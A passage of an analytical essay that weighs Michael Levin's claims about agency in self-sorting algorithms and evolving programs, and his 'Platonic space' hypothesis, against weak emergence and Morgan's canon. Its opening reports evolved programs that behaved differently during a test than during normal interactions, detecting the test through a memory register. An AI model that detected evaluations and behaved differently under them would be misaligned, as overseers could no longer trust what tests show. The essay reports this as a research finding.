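With C at 0.3, a program that used 256 steps had a chance of 0.85. As the researchers raised C, the programs evolved to stop sooner. In a minority of runs, they stopped early during the test but not during interactions. The computer placed the test input in a memory register that was always zero during interactions, and these programs came to use the difference.

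These programs have a better claim to having something at stake than the sorting cells do. Whether a kind of program lasts depends partly on what it does, and one that cannot copy itself is eventually overwritten by one that can. The programs would arguably also pass the test that Bourrat and Barron devised for living things, since a self-copier dropped at random into the soup can often persist and multiply there. A self-copier resembles a retrotransposon, a stretch of DNA that can copy itself to other places in a cell's genome, and Bourrat and Barron accept some retrotransposons as candidates for having goals.

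But a program can copy itself without having to keep itself alive. A bacterium that does nothing soon falls apart, whereas an inactive program stays exactly as it is until a mutation or another program changes it. The computer supplies the power and runs the instructions, so the program uses up no resources of its own. In the polynomial experiment, each program had a 1 in 64 chance per epoch that a mutation would replace one of its bytes. Selection favoured code that still worked after such damage, which doesn't require a program to detect or repair the damage. Similarly, lineages that stopped early interacted more often, which explains the early stopping without any program having to measure how much computation it used.

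The causal test gives a different result for the population. When Cicala and colleagues removed LDIR and its close relatives from the language, the populations evolved another way to copy, using a loop that repeats a one-byte copy instruction. This happened consistently when the tasks were in place. The evolving population adapted to the missing instruction in a way no single program would have, much as the thermostat's designers would have adapted to a different heater.

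By that reasoning, however, any evolving population might be an agent, including one of viruses or weeds. Some people may accept this. People who think an agent must be an individual with something to lose will probably conclude that the causal test has found evidence of selection instead. Copying lets a kind of program last, but it is hard to find anything in these experiments that would be worse off if the copying stopped.

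### The cost of guessing too low

In the 1890s the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed that students of animal behaviour should not explain an action by a higher mental faculty if a lower one will do. By this rule, known as Morgan's canon, explaining the clustering doesn't require a preference, since comparisons between numbers are enough.

Levin and Resnik object that the canon deliberately biases estimates of agency downward, as animism biases them upward. They argue that scientists should let experiments decide. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both make people less effective in dealing with the system. Levin and Resnik's best examples come from living tissue. They report that a stimulus applied for 24 hours led an animal to regrow a leg over the next year and a half. A researcher who assumed that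 every cell needed separate instructions might never have tried this.

They are right that underestimating what a system can do may be harmful, but underestimating and overestimating are not always equally harmful. Much about how tissue regrows is still unknown, so assuming that cells can do very little may rule out useful experiments. With the sorting cells, anyone can read the rules and rerun the program, so a sceptic loses very little by starting from the simpler explanation. Overestimating them could do more harm, for example if people took the clustering as evidence about prejudice in human societies.

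The canon is also compatible with the kind of experiment Levin and Resnik want, because it sets a default explanation that evidence can overturn. If scrambled rows recovered more of their clustering than differences in speed could explain, a follower of Morgan would have to look for an additional explanation. Bourrat and Barron take a similar middle position. They partly agree with Levin's complaint that biologists are afraid to talk about goals, but they think finding goals everywhere, which they call teleophilia, is at least as counterproductive.

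### Memory, feeling and harm

These systems rank differently on cognition, in Levin's sense of reaching beyond the present moment, than they do on agency. A bubble cell has no cognition in this sense, while a selection cell stores a target position, which is a very slight form of memory. The gene-network models rank higher, since some of them can learn an association. One could reasonably call that a minimal kind of cognition while denying that the model wants anything.

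None of this is evidence about felt experience. Levin and Resnik say they have no clear view of how or why experience arises, and that their framework does not address the question. Levin regards sentience as fundamentally tied to goal-directed activity, so he might see some connection if the cells had goals of the right kind, but the sorting experiment does not test this. Zhang and colleagues measured swaps, order and clustering, which would all be the same whether or not the cells felt anything.

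The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that anyone could wrong a sorting array. Switching off the computer before the clusters form stops the program from doing something it tends to do, but nothing in the evidence suggests that this is bad for the numbers. Levin and Resnik expect new kinds of engineered beings to raise serious questions about what people owe them, and some may well do so. But calling something an "agent" cannot settle what people owe it when the term also applies to thermostats and corporations.

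## Where unprescribed behaviour comes from

Levin argues that some of what living things and programs do comes from a non-physical space of patterns, not only from physics, evolution and computer code. He holds that this space also contains the truths of mathematics. He calls it the Platonic space, after Plato's theory that physical things imitate perfect, unchanging forms, although he doubts that his patterns are unchanging. The main alternative is that clustering follows entirely from the cells' rules, the starting row and the order of turns.

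### Levin's argument step by step

Levin (2026), in *Ingressing Minds*, put the hypothesis forward in the journal *Philosophies* that September. "Ingression", a term he shares with the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, means the entry of a pattern into the physical world. Six months earlier, in *A short argument on Platonic Space* (2026), Levin had broken the reasoning into steps so that readers could say which one they reject. Together with his lectures, it comes to roughly this:

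1. Some facts, such as those of mathematics, are not physical facts.
2. People discover these facts and do not invent them.
3. Mathematical facts shape what physical things do, but nothing in the physical world can change them.
4. They belong to an ordered space of patterns, in which understanding one pattern helps people find others.
5. Some of the patterns in this space are kinds of mind.
6. Anything that people or nature build, even a short program, can receive patterns from the space that nobody put in.

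Levin often uses the number e as an example. It is about 2.718 and turns up wherever something grows in proportion to its size. The sum 1 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/24 and so on approaches e, and its first five terms come to about 2.708. Anyone who starts from the usual basic assumptions about sets gets the same value, and different physical constants at the Big Bang would not have changed it. Levin grants that some people think we create such patterns, and he isn't sure how much of his argument would change if they were right.

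In *Platonic Space*, a short talk, Levin uses cicadas that come out of the ground every 13 or 17 years to show mathematics shaping biology. He says a biologist who keeps asking why ends up "in the math department". One common explanation is that these cycles help cicadas avoid predators because 13 and 17 are prime. A predator whose numbers peak every four years could meet a 12-year brood every time the brood emerged, but would meet a 13-year brood only once in 52 years.

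Levin calls such benefits "free lunches". If two angles of a flat triangle have evolved to be 70 and 60 degrees, the third must be 50, so it doesn't have to evolve separately. Similarly, some proteins in a cell's membrane let electric current through only at certain voltages, much as a transistor does. Once such a protein has evolved, a few copies can form a logic gate, and the gate's properties don't have to evolve separately.

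Levin is fairly open about how firm each step is. In the short talk, he calls the influence of mathematics on the physical world "pretty hard to argue with". He presents the ordered space as an optional, metaphysical claim that he cannot prove but recommends because it encourages research. He treats the presence of minds in the space as an empirical claim. In *Platonic space*, a March 2025 blog post, Levin (2025) had called his thoughts "speculative, very much in flux", and he introduced the claim about minds with "I make the conjecture", as quoted in Science and Culture's *Burgess's Ultimate Engineering Challenges Maverick Michael Levin* (2026).

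Levin presents the last two steps as a kind of scepticism. He says we can't assume that mathematics covers everything in the space, or that only living material can receive patterns from it. That is reasonable, but declining to rule out minds in the space isn't a reason to think it contains any.

### Deriving a pattern by running the rules

*Weak Emergence*, by the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), gives an account of unprescribed patterns that does not require a further space. It considers a system made of small parts, with a rule that fixes how the parts change. A large-scale state of the system is weakly emergent if it follows from that rule and the external conditions, but can be derived only by simulation, which means applying the rule step by step. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside.

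His main example is Conway's Game of Life, in which every square of a grid is either live or dead. A dead square becomes live if exactly three of its eight neighbours were live at the previous step. A live square stays live if two or three of its neighbours were live, and otherwise dies.

Suppose three squares in a horizontal line are live. Each end square has only one live neighbour, so it dies, while the middle square has two and survives. The squares directly above and below the middle one each touch all three live squares, so they become live. The line is now vertical, and at the next step it becomes horizontal again. Because it keeps alternating, anyone can predict its state after a million steps without running the game.

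A glider, made of five live squares, is almost as predictable. Its shape reappears every four steps, one square further along a diagonal, so in 400 steps it travels 100 squares if nothing gets in its way. The rule only switches squares on and off, and contains no instruction to travel.

The R pentomino also starts as five live squares, but it grows irregularly, leaving debris and sending out gliders. Bedau says that, as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow for ever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps. If running it really is the only way to find this out, the end of its growth is weakly emergent.

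In the sorting program, the cells' swapping rules take the place of Conway's rule, and the external conditions are the starting row, the algotypes and the schedule. Together, these determine the aggregation value at every moment. Levin accepts this. Zhang and colleagues conceded that there is no magic in their results, and in the talk *Patterns of Form and Behavior Beyond Emergence* Levin says that "none of this is magic", because neither physics nor the algorithm prohibits the behaviour. But he objects that the behaviour is neither explicit nor obvious in the code, so he looks for another source.

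The clustering may be too easy to derive to count as weakly emergent by Bedau's definition. Finding exactly where the clusters form in a particular row probably requires running the program. But the earlier calculation for very fast selection cells gave an aggregation of 2/3 directly from the rules. The general tendency to cluster is therefore more like the glider's motion than the fate of the R pentomino.

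### Whether "emergence" only names surprise

Levin thinks that calling a pattern emergent explains very little. In the same talk, he describes emergence as "a measure of surprise", since people use the word for facts they did not expect. He acknowledges that the concept has the advantage of letting scientists keep to the physical world, but he finds it pessimistic because it leaves them recording one curious fact after another. He and Hananel Hazan organised an online symposium from autumn 2025 partly to find something more useful, according to its host page (Levin (2025), in *Symposium on the Platonic Space*).

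This complaint is reasonable for some uses of the word. Saying only that clustering is an emergent property doesn't explain why the cells cluster.

It doesn't apply to Bedau's definition, which he says is "metaphysical, not epistemological". The definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone knows about them. A being that could calculate at any speed would still have to simulate the R pentomino if no shortcut exists, and the result would be weakly emergent even if it surprised nobody. Some philosophers doubt that he can define emergence this way without referring to knowledge. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports an objection by Wilson (2013) that an idea built on what one can derive has to be about knowledge, and then offers a metaphysical reading in reply.

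That dispute matters little for the sorting cells, because the speed explanation can be stated without the word "emergence". It predicts that the clusters will fade when all the numbers are different, and that bubble cells with two different speeds will cluster even though they follow the same rule. Adding a Platonic source for the clustering doesn't improve either prediction.

Researchers can systematically map which systems produce which patterns, as Levin wants to do, without assuming a Platonic space. The physicists who studied mixtures of fast and slow particles did this using ordinary mechanics. They changed the ratio of friction between the particles and found roughly where separation begins.

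Levin could answer that this proves his point, because the physicists assumed that the facts were orderly. He says that anyone with a research agenda has already accepted that they are studying a structured space of truths. If the ordered space is no more than that, most scientists can accept it without changing their views, but it doesn't support the idea that the space sends patterns into programs.

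### From mathematical truths to minds

Mathematical realists, or Platonists, who believe that numbers exist independently of us, can accept the first three steps fairly comfortably but may still hesitate over the word "shape". Closer to Truth's *Levin's Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* points out that philosophers have traditionally thought abstract objects cannot cause anything, and asks how Levin's patterns could.

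In *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, Levin answers by appealing to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's account of causation, in which A causes B if changing A would have changed B. He doesn't mean that one event pushes another. He argues that if different numbers had been prime, the cicadas would have had different cycles.

If 13 were not prime, it would be the product of two smaller whole numbers, and it is hard to say what else would then be true of arithmetic, let alone of cicadas. The difficulty is plainer in the sorting program. An experimenter can change the clustering by changing the cells' rules, the starting row or the schedule, but cannot keep all three the same and change only the fact that they lead to clustering. By Pearl's test, then, the rules, the row and the schedule are causes, while the mathematical fact is something an experimenter cannot vary.

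Arithmetic alone also doesn't explain the cicadas' 13-year cycle. It determines how often two cycles coincide, but if the predator explanation is right, the prime number matters only because predators ate cicadas with other cycles, while the 13-year cicadas survived to breed and became common.

Even if one accepts the word "cause", minds seem different from numbers. A mind learns, forgets and changes its plans, whereas the argument that e is independent relies on e being unable to have any other value. Levin suspects that the patterns are active and may interact in a sort of chemistry, though he says he has no evidence yet. But the more the patterns change, the less they resemble the mathematical facts that made the space plausible.

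He could point to the gene-network models. Their equations are mathematical objects, and some of them can learn an association, which he calls a free gift from the mathematics of networks. So perhaps a pattern can be both mathematical and a very simple mind. However, the table of how the four-node network responds to food and bell is the same before and after training. Learning happens only when a cell or a computer goes through those states over time. A realist can believe that the table exists independently of us without believing that it learns.

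Matt Segall, a philosopher sympathetic to Levin, makes a related distinction in *A Dialogue with Michael Levin*. He suggests that Whitehead would separate the realm of pure possibilities from the actual events that select some of them and make them real. On that view, one can accept a Platonic realm and still hold that the selection happens in the physical world.

Levin also uses his comparison with mathematics to answer an old objection to dualism, the view that mind and matter are separate. Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a non-physical mind could move a body. Levin replies that physics already has this problem, since non-physical mathematical facts make a difference to physical things without supplying energy.

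That is true of the triangle's third angle, because nothing has to push it to 50 degrees once the other two are fixed. If minds make a difference only in this way, the rest of the system already settles what happens, and the mind adds no influence of its own. If minds do more, Elisabeth's question returns. In the sorting program, a pattern that did more would have to change at least one swap, which the code doesn't allow.

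So a realist about mathematics doesn't have to accept the step from mathematics to minds, and has some reason to resist it. Someone who already believes on other grounds that minds are non-physical may find Levin's picture attractive, but not because of facts about numbers.

### Which step the sorting experiment supports

The sorting result is most directly relevant to the idea that even short programs receive patterns nobody put in. It supports the claim that nobody put them in, if that means the clustering is unprescribed.

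It gives no comparable support to the word "receive". The preprint of *Ingressing Minds* argues that surprising abilities in systems with no history of selection for them suggest "an additional input". But a lack of selection rules out only selection as the source. The sorting cells were never selected for clustering, yet the rules, the row and the schedule account for it. Levin also asks when the computation behind the behaviour of xenobots and anthrobots took place, as they have no such history either. For the sorting cells, the computer did the computation during the run, one comparison at a time.

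The experiment illustrates the claim that mathematical facts matter to physical things. It is a mathematical fact that these rules, applied to random rows, usually lead to clustering, and this would hold on any computer that ran them correctly, or for a person moving numbered cards. This is a problem for *Constraint, Not Ingression* (2026), a blog essay arguing that physical constraints explain all of Levin's evidence, because the constraint here comes from the rules rather than from anything particular to silicon. But a pocket calculator adding two and two illustrates the same claim, so the clustering is not special evidence for it.

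The clustering would support the claim about minds only if it were a competence of some kind. No cell can read an algotype (the algorithm a cell runs), although Levin says the cells can "recognize other cells running the same algorithm as them". If they could, something in the program would call for a psychological explanation.

Levin extends the idea to language models, whose text he thinks may distract people from whatever else the models do. He suspects that if even bubble sort held surprises, much larger programs may receive all sorts of unexpected patterns, though he says we may not be smart enough yet to check for them. It is sensible to look beyond the output a program was asked for, but the sorting results are weak evidence about language models, because the sorting cells follow hand-written rules, while training shapes nearly everything a language model does. A researcher who found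 an odd behaviour in a model would first have to show that it did not come from the training data or the training procedure.

### How people have received the hypothesis

When Levin shared the *Philosophies* paper on X, he wrote that none of his unpopular positions had drawn more pushback than this one. "Time will tell if this pans out or not; I've placed my bets," he added. Natalie Wolchover quotes him in her Quanta Magazine column *Does Behavior Emerge From Beyond the Physical World?* (30 November 2026). She calls the idea a provocative theory from a provocative biologist and mentions that his experiments have earned him a cult following outside academia.

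The critics object on different grounds. *Constraint, Not Ingression*, which responded to the preprint in May, describes mathematics as a very powerful way of describing things, not a realm with causal force. Science and Culture, which promotes intelligent design, welcomes Levin's break with standard biology but argues that the patterns need a designer, because without one they would not yield only optimal designs. The sorting cells fit that argument poorly, because their clustering stopped well short of what the task allowed and did not help the sorting.

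Segall, a sympathetic reader, finds deep similarities between Levin's ideas and Whitehead's philosophy, as well as possible tensions. Packy McCormick's profile for LIFE (*Does a Worm Have Thoughts?*) is openly admiring, though it leads with the two-headed flatworms that Levin's laboratory produced without altering their genes. People can be impressed by those worms and still reject the Platonic space. Levin says he isn't claiming the support of the colleagues who did the biology and computation in his talk. According to him, a few engineers and mathematicians at his symposium suggested that even ordinary mathematical objects may be more capable than he assumes.

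### What a test would need

Levin wants people to judge the hypothesis by the research it leads to. His short talk lists several projects, such as working out which built systems receive which patterns and whether the space is dense or sparse, and measuring how much more people get out of a system than they put in. He doesn't name a result that would disprove the hypothesis.

The most concrete project is the search for what he calls free compute, meaning useful computation that the physical system did not pay for. Sorting is a good place to look, because mathematicians know its minimum cost. A comparison between two numbers has two possible results, so at best it halves the number of orders the row might be in. For the roughly 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orders of 100 different numbers, this gives:

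minimum average number of comparisons ≈ log₂(9 × 10¹⁵⁷) ≈ 525

Rows of selection cells, the most efficient of the self-sorting rows, needed 1,096 swaps on average. Each swap followed at least one comparison, so these rows averaged more than twice the minimum number of comparisons and show no sign of free compute.

A program that learns about the order of a row only by comparing numbers can't sort it with 300 comparisons on average while following its code, because that is below the proven minimum. If a row did sort itself with so few, it would be getting information from somewhere else, and an engineer who saw such a result would look for a fault in the computer or a mistake in the count. More generally, no single run of a deterministic program can reveal an extra source of information, as long as the program runs correctly.

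Levin's approach could still predict the behaviour of new programs better than its rivals. To test this, researchers could write twenty new sorting rules and pair them off. Before anyone ran the mixtures, one group would predict the clustering in each from how fast the cells move and where they can go. Another would predict it from a map of the Platonic space, based on earlier experiments. The most informative pairs would have equal speeds and equal freedom to move, because the first group would expect no clustering in them.

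Nobody can run this contest yet, because the second group has no map. Levin says of the structure of the space that "we really don't know". If the second group had a map and won, his framework would meet his own standard of prediction and control. Anyone could still read the map as a catalogue of what different rules lead to. To show that some entries were minds, researchers would also need evidence that those entries learn or prefer one outcome to another. Levin's group hopes to look for such evidence by trying standard behavioural tests on mathematical objects themselves.
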